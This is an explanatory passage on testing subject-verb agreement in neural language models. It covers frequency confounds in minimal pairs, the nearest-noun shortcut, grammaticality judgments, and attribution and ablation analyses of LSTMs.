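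The same ambiguity can affect a test that compares two verbs after the same words, such as "emerge" and "emerges" after "The moons". Under the table's assumptions, if messages about one moon are more than about 1,000 times as common as messages about several, an ideal predictor should prefer "emerges", because "moons" is then more likely to be a slip for "moon" than the intended word. A wrong answer would then reflect how common each message is, not a failure to learn agreement.

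Researchers can control for this by keeping the subject fixed and changing only the noun between it and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinet". How often people write about several keys affects both versions about equally. If the model gets the verb right only in the first version, the intervening noun is the likely cause.

A correct answer on a well-matched pair does not show that the model used the rule, because the nearest-noun shortcut also gives the right answer for every pair without a misleading noun. Matching the messages makes the comparison fair, but only sentences where the shortcut fails can distinguish it from the rule.

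Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical tests more than grammar. A model could have learned agreement perfectly and still be unable to answer if the word "grammatical" never appeared in its training data. Hu and colleagues therefore expect this method to underestimate what models have learned. Lawrence and colleagues avoided the problem by training their networks on labelled sentences, but this left the networks with only a few hundred examples to learn from.

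The linguists' objection still partly holds, because a single probability mixes the message with the grammar and cannot show whether the network keeps them apart internally. Evidence from inside the network addresses this more directly. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* divides a network's preference for a verb form among the words that came before it. The networks did better at agreement where they distinguished the subject more clearly from the other nouns, and the paper takes this as evidence that they match verbs with their subjects instead of relying on accidental correlations. But this link is itself a correlation, and the method involves choices about how to divide the preference. Switching off a number unit is a stronger test, because it changes the network and shows which sentences it then gets wrong.
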